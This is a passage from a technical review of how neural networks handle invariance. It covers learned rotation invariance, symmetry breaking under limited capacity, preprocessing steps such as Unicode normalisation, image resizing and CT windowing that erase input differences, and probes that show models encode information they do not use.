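The first two networks are almost equally accurate, but the augmented one apparently learned a separate set of features for each orientation. The figure of 0.17 may exaggerate this, because the maps keep only pixels with at least 90% of the highest influence, and a small shift in influence can produce a very different map. But other evidence supports it. Copies of one digit in different orientations could land far apart in the network's last hidden layer while remaining among digits of the same class. The network could classify the copies correctly without bringing them closer together, so training did not require it to.

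A network that has learned each orientation separately should become less invariant on unfamiliar images. Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing and found that the augmented network's invariance fell quickly, even while the images were still mostly digits. The network with built-in invariance and the network with the penalty both stayed invariant.

But the penalty lowered accuracy by about 6 points and made the network less sensitive to small changes in general, not only to rotation. Moskalev and colleagues measured this sensitivity as the strongest response that any small change of a fixed size could produce. They prove that minimising the penalty can't increase this sensitivity in a linear network, and in the five-layer networks they found it considerably lower with the penalty than with augmentation alone. They had increased the penalty until saliency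 similarity reached at least 0.95, so a milder one might have reduced accuracy less.

### Why the tests seem to disagree

Kvinge and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, that learned invariance "mildly generalizes". They trained convolutional networks on rotated digits and tested them on noisy, blurred and colour-inverted digits, on characters from other alphabets and on grey photographs. On these images, the trained networks' representations were much more invariant than those of untrained networks, and came fairly close to those of networks with rotation built in.

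The studies used different networks and different images. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which may help an invariance carry over, and a noisy digit is much closer to the training data than a shirt. But the results could all be true even of one network, because the studies also made different comparisons. These invented figures show how:

| Network and test images | Variance across rotations | Variance across images | Ratio |
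|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, digits or clothing | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Trained on rotated digits, tested on digits | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Trained on rotated digits, tested on clothing | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |

Training lowers the variance across rotations on digits and raises it on clothing, as Lyle and colleagues found. But it also lowers the ratio on clothing from 0.80 to 0.50, so some invariance has carried over, as Kvinge and colleagues found. The ratio is still ten times as high on clothing as on digits, which fits the rapid deterioration that Moskalev and colleagues saw. Training makes a network respond more strongly to almost everything, so the raw variance can rise even while the share due to rotation falls. The weaker responses of untrained networks would also explain why the ones Kvinge and colleagues tested gave such steady answers under rotation.

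On this evidence, learned invariance is mostly tied to the training data, though some of it carries over to unfamiliar data. The effects of earlier training can also persist after the training data change. Kvinge and colleagues trained four kinds of network to recognise ships from overhead, where any orientation is possible. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights trained on ImageNet, where dogs and cars are nearly always upright. After 10,000 training steps, the networks that started from ImageNet weights still had less rotation-invariant representations, although they tended to be slightly more accurate. The comparison of rotation invariance was less clear at the output.

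### A robot model under unfamiliar conditions

Most of these tests used small networks and simple pictures. *PICA-WAM* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on a world action model, a robot controller that predicts the next stretch of video and generates the robot's movements together. The robot should move the same way when the scene is foggy or the table has a different texture.

The group showed the model two views of the same moment in a simulation, one normal and one visually altered. They measured how far the alteration moved the model's features and divided this by the distance between the features of two different moments in the same task. A value of 1 means that a change in appearance moves the features as much as a change in the situation does. This comparison is better than one with random images because the controller has to distinguish between moments to perform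 the task.

They compared a model trained on normal video with two trained on altered video. One of those two also had an alignment objective, which trained its action features for an altered clip to match those that a slowly updated copy of the model computed from the normal clip. They tested the models on familiar kinds of alteration (blur and fog) and unfamiliar kinds (glass blur, new lighting, new backgrounds and different camera positions). The sensitivity figures come from the ninth layer of each stream. Drift is the distance between the paths the robot's hand takes when it acts on each view.

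| Training | Video sensitivity, unfamiliar | Action sensitivity, unfamiliar | Drift, familiar (mm) | Drift, unfamiliar (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal video | 0.755 | 0.486 | 16.14 | 16.42 |
| Altered video | 0.655 | 0.189 | 9.41 | 11.24 |
| Altered video and alignment | 0.455 | 0.075 | 5.49 | 6.21 |

Augmentation reduced drift by 42% on familiar alterations and 32% on unfamiliar ones, so much of the benefit carried over. However, the unfamiliar alterations were only partly new, because new lighting and a moved camera somewhat resemble the changes in brightness and colour and the slight rotations used in training.

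The result also varied with depth. On unfamiliar alterations, augmentation made the middle layers that process video less sensitive but made layers 21 to 25 more sensitive than in the model trained on normal video, so an auditor who measured only the middle layers would have missed the increase. To test whether this affected the robot's planned movement, Zou and colleagues ran each model on the normal view and replaced the features in layers 21 to 25 with those from the altered view. This shifted the planned movement in the augmented model 84% as much as in the model trained on normal video, compared with 35% in the aligned model.

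Zou and colleagues blame the training objective. The model has to predict altered video accurately, so it must keep track of the altered appearance, but it isn't required to represent the two versions of a scene alike. Their results fit this explanation, since adding that requirement reduced sensitivity to both familiar and unfamiliar alterations. The aligned model doesn't seem to have lost sensitivity in general, as the penalised digit networks did. The sensitivity score is relative to changes in the task, and the aligned model's average success under five kinds of altered scene was 83.1%, up from 79.0% with augmentation alone.

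### When the best model is asymmetric

A network may also respond to rotation on its own training data, and more augmentation won't always fix that. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026) proves that the best available model can be asymmetric even with unlimited, perfectly symmetric data and flawless training.

Suppose a model has to measure how closely two directions in space, x and y, agree. The answer is

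x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃,

which stays the same if both directions rotate together. Now suppose that the model can afford only two products. The best it can do is something like x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, which ignores the third axis. If both directions rotate, its answer changes. It could ignore a different axis instead, but it has to ignore one. The only rotation-invariant model with two products gives the same answer to every pair, which is useless.

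More complicated comparisons of directions divide into blocks of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and a symmetric model has to use each block whole or not at all. Let each component in the first three blocks contribute 1, 0.64 and 0.36 to the signal (the part of the answer that a model can capture). A model with room for six components does best with the first block, the second and two components of the third:

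1 + 3 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 = 3.64.

A symmetric model has to stop after two blocks, which gives 2.92 and leaves two places empty. In general, suppose U is the signal from the best individual components, I is the signal from the best whole blocks, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers. Symmetry then raises the expected loss by (U − I)/2σ². Whenever U is larger than I, every optimal model is asymmetric.

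This applies to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare pieces of the input, because each head compares them using a limited number of components. Chlon and Chlon trained single heads with 1 to 20 components to reproduce a rotation-invariant comparison. The heads' sensitivity to rotation was 0.002 to 0.007 with 1, 4, 9 or 16 components, the numbers at which whole blocks fit exactly, and 0.20 to 0.87 with any other number.

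Those heads learned the comparison scores directly. Heads in real transformers turn scores into shares of attention, and the prediction was less reliable for heads that do this. When attention was concentrated on fewer items, asymmetric heads beat every symmetric head built from whole blocks at 16 of the 20 sizes. With 10 components, however, the trained head was asymmetric but performed worse than the best symmetric one, so its asymmetry came from training settling on a poor solution, not from limited capacity.

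Capacity probably doesn't explain the failures on clothing. The digit network with rotation built in was slightly more accurate than the augmented one, so the symmetry doesn't seem to have taken up too much capacity. In large models, limited capacity may have little effect for directions in ordinary space, since heads with 64 or 128 components have room for the strongest blocks. But blocks grow quickly with the number of dimensions. For directions in 16 dimensions their sizes are 1, 16, 135 and 800, and a head with 64 components can't fit the block of size 135.

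Chlon and Chlon suggest testing for this cause by training models of several sizes and checking whether the sensitivity nearly vanishes where whole blocks fit. The developer can do that, but an auditor with only the finished model can't, so the auditor can't treat a network's sensitivity to rotation as proof that the developer left rotations out of training or used too few.

### What a low score on familiar data shows

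Suppose an auditor tests a digit classifier on new digits and finds a normalised variance of 0.04 for rotation. The auditor may conclude that rotating digits like these changes the measured units much less than switching between digits does. The score doesn't show whether this holds for clothing, or even for digits from a different scanner. To find out, the auditor has to repeat the measurement on data from the setting where the model will be used. Blending the familiar images into the new ones, as Moskalev and colleagues did, can show how soon the invariance starts to fail as the images become less familiar.

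Even at 0.04, the unit in the worked example still carries information about rotation, because its four values all differ and a later layer could use them to tell the rotations apart. A model's answer can also stay the same when its representation changes, so the auditor should measure the output as well. Comparing the model with an untrained network of the same design shows how much apparent invariance comes from responding weakly to everything.

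The need for further testing depends on whether the invariance is desirable. If a classifier should ignore rotation, showing that it does so on familiar data is only a first step, because the invariance may fail on other data. If the correct answer should change, as when someone mirrors a mammogram and asks which breast it shows, giving the same answer on familiar films is a fault regardless of how the model handles other films.

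## Differences that preprocessing erases before the model sees them

More training may stop a model from wrongly giving two inputs the same answer, but not if the preprocessing p turns those inputs, x and x′, into the same thing. Every model that uses p must then treat them alike. If the model picks its answers partly at random, as chatbots usually do, each answer is as likely for x as for x′. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for x and "no" for x′, and the model answers "yes" with probability q. It is right with probability q on x and at most 1 − q on x′, so its average accuracy on the two is at most one half. Longer reasoning can change q, but the average still can't exceed one half.

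*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole test. If preprocessing merges a share κ of the test's pairs, no model can exceed an accuracy of 1 − κ/2, so merging 20% of the pairs caps accuracy at 90%. The bound assumes that both members of a pair count equally. In ordinary data one member may be far more common, and a model that always gives the common answer will look accurate.

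This argument requires p to be the model's only source of information about the input. A system that also receives a high-resolution crop or the picture's original dimensions may still distinguish x from x′. The two results must also match exactly, so 99.9% similarity is not enough.

Sometimes the preprocessing settings alone show that two different images can become identical. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined the resize settings of 20 image-preprocessing configurations. For 17 of them, they could construct two images that had opposite right answers but became identical after resizing. For the other three, they proved that their method couldn't produce such a pair. When they gave 18 of the pairs to models, the answer scores were identical for both images in every pair, but in none of the 18 control pairs. They built the images by adding patterns that resizing cancels out, so the audit doesn't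 show that such pairs are common among photographs.

### Characters that turn into other characters

Computers can store the same text in several ways. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. Normalisation chooses one form. The cautious version, NFC, merges only sequences that represent the same character. A stronger version, NFKC, also merges variants that may look different and sometimes mean different things. NFKC and two other common steps have these effects:

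| Step | First input | Second input | What the model receives for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC | 10² (one hundred) | 102 | 102 |
| NFKC | 1¼ (one and a quarter) | 11⁄4 (eleven quarters) | 11⁄4 |
| Lower-casing | US (the country) | us | us |
| Deleting Arabic vowel marks | kataba ("he wrote") | kutub ("books") | ktb |

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to changing letter case. Elsewhere, the Consortium says NFKC loses information and is best for restricted uses such as identifiers.

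Lowercasing turns "US" and "us" into the same word, but context can still show which one the writer meant, as in "the us economy". A model is certain to confuse two inputs only if preprocessing makes them identical, as when "Canada sold it to US" and "Canada sold it to us" both become "canada sold it to us".

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) compared tokenizers, the programs that prepare text and cut it into tokens, the units a language model reads. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, using a different existing tokenizer for each model but the same architecture, mixture of texts, training budget and starting weights for shared tokens. Only the tokenizer from a model called XGLM applied NFKC.

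The test consisted of easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, and altered versions with the same right answers. The score is the relative fall in accuracy, so a drop from 95% to 45% counts as 53%. Decorative Unicode characters, such as circled letters, reduced accuracy by 11% with the XGLM tokenizer and by 51% to 61% with the other tokenizers. Superscript or subscript characters reduced it by 8% with XGLM and by 58% to 71% with the others.

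The tokenizers differ in other ways, such as vocabulary size, but NFKC is very probably the reason for this gap. On upside-down text, which NFKC can't undo, XGLM's accuracy fell by 87%, the most of any model. But the benchmark makes NFKC look better than it is, because the alterations are meant to leave the right answer unchanged. Treating a superscript 2 as a plain 2 can therefore raise a tokenizer's score, while confusing 10² with 102 never lowers it.

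Some tokenizers merge inputs in less obvious ways. The tokenizers of the models XGLM and mBERT replace every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with one space. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to an "if", so two programs that differ only in whether the last line is indented can do different things, but these tokenizers make them identical. The mBERT tokenizer also replaces some words with a single "unknown" symbol, so the model can't distinguish them. In one Turkish question, it did this to the correctly spelled word for "cow's", *ineğin*, but split the misspelling *inekin* into two ordinary pieces.

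Arabic writers usually omit the marks for short vowels, though they may add them where a reader could misread a word. Deleting the marks therefore changes little in most text, but it can remove them where the writer thought they were needed. Kashirskiy, Lipinski and Makarov (2025), in *AraToken*, built Arabic tokenizers with and without the marks. Their best tokenizer used 1.218 tokens per word with the marks and 1.199 without, so keeping them added few tokens.

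They also tested merging four forms of the letter alif, whose differences can indicate grammar or a word's origin. They expected merging to help, but a small language model adapted to Arabic had a loss (its average error in predicting text) of 3.03 with the forms merged and 2.43 with them kept separate. This is weak evidence that the distinction helped, because such losses are normally averaged per token and the two versions divide the text into different tokens.

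Running a preprocessing step on real text shows how often it changes the text. In *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages*, Brahma, Karthika and colleagues (2025) found that standardising the spelling of nasal sounds changed 13,621 of 312,500 words in a standard test set, or 4.36%. Many of these changes presumably only merge two spellings of one word. To find the harmful ones, an auditor could run the step on a word list, group the words that come out the same, and ask a speaker of the language to check the groups.

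### Differences that survive in awkward pieces

A tokenizer can also keep a difference but cut the text into unfamiliar pieces, and the model then tends to be erratic rather than invariant. All 14 TokSuite models recognised a cubic metre, written m^3, as a unit of volume. Altıntaş and colleagues then changed the formatting in ways that left the right answer the same, and the tokenizers erased nothing that mattered. With dollar signs around m^3, as scientists write it when typesetting formulas, only eight models recognised it. With braces around the 3 as well, only two did.

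Vowel marks cause the same trouble in Farsi, where they are also optional. Adding them to the questions reduced accuracy by 21% to 60% depending on the tokenizer, and by 41% on average. Deleting the marks first would have prevented them from affecting the models' answers, but the models would also have been unable to distinguish words that differ only in their marks.

Capital letters have unpredictable effects when the tokenizer preserves them. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the letter case of prompts for 13 models. When the surrounding text was in lower case, capitalising the words that contained the answer increased attention to them in every text model they tested that doesn't reason at length before answering. Accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

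An auditor can compare the token sequences of two inputs to tell whether preprocessing erased the difference between them or the tokenizer just split the text awkwardly. If the sequences are identical, the model can tell the inputs apart only if the preprocessing changes or it gets extra information. If they differ, training might help, though a larger model alone helped little in TokSuite. With one tokenizer, accuracy fell by an average of 26% in models with 300 million and one billion parameters, and by 22% in a model with seven billion.

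### Small objects in shrunken images

Shrinking an image by a factor of s in each direction leaves an object with 1/s² of its pixels. *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection* (Buyukdemirci and Saritas, 2026) measured how this affects breast mass detection. The mammograms were 3,584 pixels high and 2,816 wide after padding, so a mass filling 0.15% of the image covers about 15,100 pixels. Shrinking the image to a height of 1,600 leaves the mass with about 3,000 pixels (roughly 55 × 55), and shrinking it to 512 leaves about 310 (roughly 18 × 18).

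They trained 18 detectors at six image resolutions, keeping each detector's starting weights and augmentation the same at every resolution. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more masses with fewer false alarms. For the smallest third of masses, the median score rose from 0.367 at the lowest resolution to 0.441 at the highest. It rose by only 0.007 for medium masses and 0.032 for large ones. In one mammogram with two small masses side by side, one of nine detectors found both masses at the lowest resolution, and seven of nine found both at the highest.

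The comparison of medians is less controlled than the training, because the analysis excluded 51 of the 108 combinations of detector and size for scoring below 0.60 overall, so the two medians may come from different detectors. A larger input also gives the network more positions at which to detect a mass, so the gain does not prove that shrinking had destroyed the information. Buyukdemirci and Saritas could have separated these explanations by enlarging the 512-pixel images back to 1,600 pixels and training on those, which would restore the positions but not the lost detail.

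Microcalcifications, calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer, are a harder case. They typically measure 0.1 to 0.5 mm. *MammoDiff*, a system that shrinks mammograms to 256 × 256 pixels, missed 40% of cancers at its chosen threshold, and its developers expect that the low resolution contributed. They estimate that a microcalcification spans 1 to 3 pixels at this size, but that seems too high. If the image covers 24 cm from top to bottom, each pixel covers 0.94 mm, so even a 0.5 mm microcalcification is only about half a pixel wide.

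Suppose resizing averages the brightness over each new pixel, and a speck is 40 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. A 0.5 mm speck fills 28% of the pixel's area and raises its value by about 11 levels, which a model could still detect. A 0.1 mm speck fills 1.1% and raises it by 0.45 of a level. Rounding to whole levels removes this smaller increase slightly more than half the time, leaving an image identical to one without the speck.

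General-purpose models have the same weakness. In *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), adding blank borders to pictures lowered the accuracy of models that answer questions about images by up to 10%, because preprocessing then shrank the enlarged picture. Models that accept images at their original size were barely affected.

### Lost proportions and brightness

Many pipelines stretch every picture to a square. Repeating each column of a square picture once makes everything in it twice as wide, and a resize step that averages neighbouring pairs of columns turns the result back into exactly the original picture. The model therefore can't tell a circle in the original from the ellipse in the widened version unless it also receives the original dimensions.

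Medical scans can lose differences in brightness as well. According to *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation*, the densities in a CT scan run from about −1024 to +3071 Hounsfield units, while most image networks were designed for 256 levels. A developer can squeeze the whole range into 256 levels or select a narrower window and clip everything outside it. *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* uses a window from 0 to 100 units as an example. Each choice erases a difference that the other keeps:

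| Two densities in the scan | Levels with the whole range | Levels with a window from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −850 and −600 (lung) | 11 and 26 | 0 and 0 |
| 32 and 40 (soft tissue) | 66 and 66 | 82 and 102 |

*RIQE* (2026), a measure of CT image quality, uses a window from −1000 to 1000 because a soft-tissue window would destroy the detail in the lungs. The wider window still clipped 0.26% of the pixels inside the body, in dense bone and metal. A model can also be given several windows at once. *Representation geometry shapes task performance in vision-language modeling for CT enterography* (2026) put three windows into the red, green and blue channels and reached 56.8% accuracy, the best of the encodings tested, on a task where guessing gives 33%.

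File formats can also erase differences. *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection* reports that performance fell when mammograms were saved as 8-bit PNG files, which hold 256 gray levels, and that switching to 16-bit files restored it.

Rescaling each image between its own darkest and brightest points removes the absolute brightness, so two scans that differ only by a constant amount come out the same. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* describes this kind of rescaling for wrist X-rays and calls the resulting differences minor and usually imperceptible to people. That may be fine for finding a fracture, but in a CT scan the absolute value helps to identify the tissue, so the same step could remove information the model needs.

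### When training and use have different preprocessing

Developers may train a model with one set of preprocessing steps, p₁, and release a product that uses another, p₂. For instance, a different team may have rewritten the code, or a phone may shrink photographs before sending them. An audit that uses p₁ then does not describe the system that customers use.

If p₂ merges inputs that p₁ keeps apart, the audit will report a sensitivity that the product lacks. For example, a detector might find small masses in the laboratory but miss them in a clinic that stores smaller copies of the images. If p₁ merges inputs that p₂ keeps apart, the product will expose the model to differences that were absent from its training, and its response to them is unpredictable. A model trained on lower-cased text, for example, may never have learned to handle capitals.

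A mismatch between two pipelines can do harm even if neither erases anything important. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, trained a network to outline fetal heads in hospital ultrasound images that were 768 pixels wide and 512 high. They then used it on images of 18 patients from a $1,350 handheld probe, which were taller than they were wide. Resizing these images to the network's input shape squashed the heads by more than a factor of two. The average error in head circumference was 49.45 mm, on heads that averaged 312 mm. With a pipeline that kept the proportions and cropped around the head, the error was 16.12 mm.

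The stretching probably didn't hide the heads, since the group reversed it exactly before measuring them. More likely, the network failed because it had not learned to outline heads of that shape. The hospital images could not have revealed the problem because they already had the proportions of the network's input, which makes stretching them the same computation as fitting them with blank borders. An auditor who tested only those images would have found an average error of 2.34 mm with either method.

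Less visible mismatches can also change answers. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) compares common software libraries, which smooth images in different ways before shrinking them. Even within one library, a classifier's top answer could depend on whether the image was resized in one step or several. The comparison didn't check answers against correct labels, so it doesn't show whether accuracy suffered.

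One remedy is to make preprocessing part of the model file. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a classifier of plant diseases, does this with its random alterations, which switch off after training, so the trained and released models share one definition. But this protects only the steps inside the file, and the paper describes resizing as an earlier step. An auditor should therefore run raw files through both p₁ and p₂ and compare the results before testing the model.

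## Differences a model encodes but does not use

If preprocessing erases a difference between two inputs, no later step can recover it. But a model can give the same answer to two inputs that its representation still separates, and a developer may then be able to fix the answers without changing the encoder. The developer can't tell from the answers alone whether the difference was erased or is still encoded.

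### Probes and interventions

The imaginary encoder reduces a mammogram to +3 for a breast pointing left and −3 for one pointing right, and its readout uses only the size of the number. A researcher can test whether the encoder keeps the direction by training a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict it from the frozen representation. The probe would always be right, so the encoder has kept the direction. The researcher can then test whether the readout uses the direction by intervening, which means editing the representation and checking whether the answer changes. Switching +3 to −3 doesn't change the answer, so the readout doesn't use the direction.

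Interventions can give misleading results. If the researcher tried to remove the direction by setting the number to 0, its size would also fall from 3 to 0. The answer might then change because the readout received a value it never normally receives, even though the readout doesn't depend on direction. An intervention therefore needs a control, such as an equally drastic edit that doesn't change the direction. An unchanged answer isn't conclusive either, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

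A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, each +1 or −1, with matching signs for a left breast and opposite signs for a right one. Multiplying them always gives the side, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), probes recovered the direction of time in a video with 73.1% accuracy from the vision encoder but only 53.0% from the last layer of the language model. The paper acknowledges that the information might survive there in a nonlinear form.

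A successful probe may have learned to predict something other than its intended target. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives an example that can be applied to restaurant reviews. Let T be 1 if the service was good and 0 if it was bad, and define N the same way for the food. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, but T + 0.5N also depends on the food.

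Klein trained probes to detect whether reviews judged the service good or bad, using reviews whose verdicts on food and service agreed 90% of the time. Many of the probes were about equally accurate. With one language model, changing only the opinion of the food shifted these probes' service scores by 54% to 83% of the usual gap between good and bad service, while swapping neutral words for synonyms barely shifted them. When the food and service verdicts were unrelated in the training data, changing the opinion of the food shifted the most accurate probes' scores by only 2% to 28% of that gap. A probe's training examples should therefore vary the difference of interest independently of anything the probe could detect instead.

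Researchers have used probes to study augmentations for some years. Yan and Huang (2020), in *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?*, made two altered copies of each photograph and trained a linear probe to say which was brighter, more zoomed in and so on. The probe used the frozen features of a ResNet-18, and guessing would be right half the time. They also repeated three of the tasks with features from one block of layers at a time. The figures are percentages correct on new photographs:

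| Property | Raw pixels | Features from all depths | Block 1 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| Contrast | 62.0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| Zooming in | 46.4 | 90.1 | 92.2 | 82.9 |
| Aspect ratio | 54.9 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 62.8 |
| Hue | 65.0 | 71.6 | 77.5 | 65.8 |

The features predicted brightness and zoom well but hue less well. Accuracy was lower in the deepest block tested, which Yan and Huang take as a sign that the network gradually removes such variation. For hue, part of the decline may be due to the probe overfitting the larger number of features in deeper layers, since its accuracy on the training photographs rose from 75.1% in block 1 to 82.1% in block 6. For zoom and aspect ratio, however, accuracy fell on the training photographs too. Yan and Huang add that a more powerful probe might recover all these properties from deep layers. Even their linear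 probe still usually identified the more zoomed-in copy, although random cropping, a standard part of ImageNet training, varies zoom.

### Identical answers from different representations

Testing a model's answers more thoroughly can't replace looking inside it. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves this with a short construction. Let h be the encoder and c the readout, so that the model computes c(h(x)). Now append any extra information q(x) to the representation and have the readout ignore it:

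h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)), c′(u, v) = c(u).

Then c′(h′(x)) = c(h(x)) for every input x. The two models give the same outputs, even on untested inputs, but their representations can differ in almost any respect.

To measure the effect, Sevetlidis took classifiers trained on two collections of small photographs, STL-10 and CIFAR-10, and appended a code that responds to alterations of the image. The measure was how far an alteration t moves the representation relative to its length:

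‖h(t(x)) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖.

For random colour changes, the average rose by 0.2300 on STL-10 and 0.1538 on CIFAR-10, so the representations became less invariant to colour. Every class score stayed the same. On STL-10, a probe identified which alteration an image had undergone with 70.3% accuracy, up from 57.3%. Appending random numbers instead didn't improve the probe's accuracy.

This example was built deliberately, so it proves that unused information is possible, but not that training often leaves it in a model. To address that question, Sevetlidis also compared networks trained in different ways to tell land birds from water birds. Ordinary training gave 87.7% accuracy, and training with a narrow bottleneck in the representation gave 88.3%. A probe could tell whether the background was land or water with 88.7% accuracy in the ordinary networks and 82.1% in the bottleneck networks. The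 two kinds of network didn't give identical answers, so this comparison is looser. The bottleneck also didn't clearly make the networks less dependent on the background. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the bottleneck networks averaged 55.2% accuracy and the ordinary networks 59.0%, with large differences between training runs.

A model's answers determine a property of its representation only if the representation would have that property under every encoder and readout that could have produced those answers. Sometimes an auditor knows enough about the model's design to establish this. For example, if the readout never gives two different representations the same output, then an invariant output implies an invariant representation. A readout that turns 512 numbers into ten class scores, as in the STL-10 classifier, normally offers no such guarantee.

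### Captions that reverse left and right

CLIP gives each image and caption a score for how well they match. If an image shows a cup to the left of a plate, "a cup left of a plate" should score higher than "a plate left of a cup". Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, found that CLIP preferred the correct caption 49.6% of the time on a large set of left-right pairs, which is no better than guessing.

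Some scoring rules provably fail here, however good the encoder is. A rule that ignores word order can't separate the captions, because both contain the same words. A rule that compares the distance between objects fails too. Suppose the cup is 0.2 of the way across the picture and the plate 0.7. The distance between them is 0.5 whichever object comes first. Subtracting their positions in the order each caption names them, however, gives 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 for one caption and +0.5 for the other. The distance rule discards the direction after the encoder has run, so retraining the encoder can't restore it.

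CLIP's own score does change when the nouns swap places, but not reliably in the right direction, so the proofs about rules that ignore such swaps don't explain its failure. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues replaced the score with a readout that needs no training. The readout finds the image patches whose features best match each noun, calculates the centre of each set, and subtracts one centre from the other. With the same frozen CLIP encoder, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 90.5%. It was 49.0% when they paired the captions with unrelated images, so the readout wasn't just picking the more plausible caption.

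The new readout helped CLIP much less on one set of photographs with four possible answers, raising its accuracy only from 27.0% to 31.6%. On the same photographs, it raised the accuracy of SigLIP2, another caption-trained encoder, from 29.2% to 74.3%. SigLIP2's features located the objects more reliably.

CLIP's usual score uses a single vector for the whole image, whereas the new readout uses the features of individual patches and their known places in the grid. The experiment therefore shows that the patch features preserve where the objects are, but not that the single vector does. A company that has stored only the single vectors may be unable to recover left and right from them.

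### Mirroring the position code

Systems that answer questions about images pass patch features to a language model, which gives them more chances to use or lose information about direction. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* attributes these systems' spatial errors partly to CLIP-style encoders and partly to flattening the image into a one-dimensional sequence for the language model. Cui and colleagues used interventions to find where several such models get information about left and right.

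The vision encoder in these models cuts the image into patches and attaches a position code to each, recording its row and column. Cui and colleagues mirrored only the columns. In an image with ten columns numbered 0 to 9, the patch in column 2 would get the code for column 7 while every pixel stayed where it was. They then compared the answers with those for a photograph that really was mirrored:

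| Model | Agreement before the edit, % | Agreement after the edit, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3 | 89.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8 | 84.3 |

The language model attaches its own position numbers to the patches. Mirroring these numbers changed at most 2.5% of the answers in these three models, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly for both the photograph and its mirror image. This is a weak test for Qwen2.5-VL, because the edit hardly alters the computation, but in InternVL3-2B the edit was large and still had little effect. Reversing the order in which the patches reached the language model also changed few answers, which suggests that these models don't get left and right from the flattened sequence.

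The language model may still have a weak backup for the encoder's column code. When Cui and colleagues removed that code from InternVL3-2B, the model answered only 44 questions correctly in both orientations. Reversing the patch order and position numbers together changed 29.5% of the answers to those questions, although the same edit does nothing when the column code is intact.

The agreement rates of 84.3% to 93.2% are weaker evidence than they seem that the models take left and right from the column code. The questions had only two options, so any edit that changes an answer produces the "mirrored" one. Even an edit that reduced a model to guessing would flip about half its answers.

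Cui and colleagues therefore rearranged the columns in other ways. They added a fourth model, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and again used questions answered correctly in both orientations. Shifting the code by half the image's width flipped 77.6% to 84.0% of the answers, nearly as many as mirroring it did (83.3% to 95.4%). But the shift also reverses the order of any two objects on opposite sides of the middle, so it isn't a neutral control.

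Random shuffles allow a fairer comparison. For somewhat more than half of the questions, the group could locate both objects and check whether a shuffle had reversed their order. Shuffles that reversed the order flipped answers 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more often than shuffles that kept it, so the order of the objects in the code affects the answer. But shuffles that kept the order still flipped 16.6% to 43.5% of answers. A model that only compared the two columns would not have changed any of those answers, so disruption probably accounts for part of the original result.

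Questions with four options (left, right, on and under) better distinguish a reversal from a random change, because a random change reaches the opposite side only one time in three. Mirroring the columns moved 72.1% to 94.9% of the answers to the opposite side. In the Qwen models, only 3% to 39% of the answers that changed under random shuffles moved to the opposite side. The half-width shift again behaved much like the mirror, at 67% to 97%. Mirroring also lowered the accuracy of the two Qwen2.5-VL models at counting objects by 15.6 and 18.3 points. The models clearly use the column code to decide between left and right, but the headline agreement overstates how much of the change is a clean reversal.

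The models still make mistakes, even if the direction gets through and they use it. Cui and colleagues swapped the objects in each question, asking where the plate is relative to the cup instead of the reverse. This reverses the correct answer, but the models gave the same answer as before in 64% to 93% of the questions they had got wrong, including ones about above and below. The language model may be failing to connect the direction to the right object, failing to find the objects, or answering from the position of one object alone.

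### Recovering an unused difference

Some video models show the gap between stored and used information more starkly. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLaVA-Video-7B could tell if a simple shape was moving left, right, up or down. The researchers varied where the shape started and stopped to make its position less of a clue to its direction. The model named the direction correctly 27.6% of the time, when guessing gives 25%. Yet a probe on its vision encoder was right 99.8% of the time, and probes on the internal state from which the language model produces its answer averaged 95.3%. Hints in the prompt raised the model's own accuracy to 34.7% at best.

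They then kept the encoder frozen and trained the layer that connects it to the language model, along with small adapters inside the language model. After training on 100,000 artificial videos, the model was right 99.7% of the time on new videos of the same kind, so the encoder's output already contained the necessary information.

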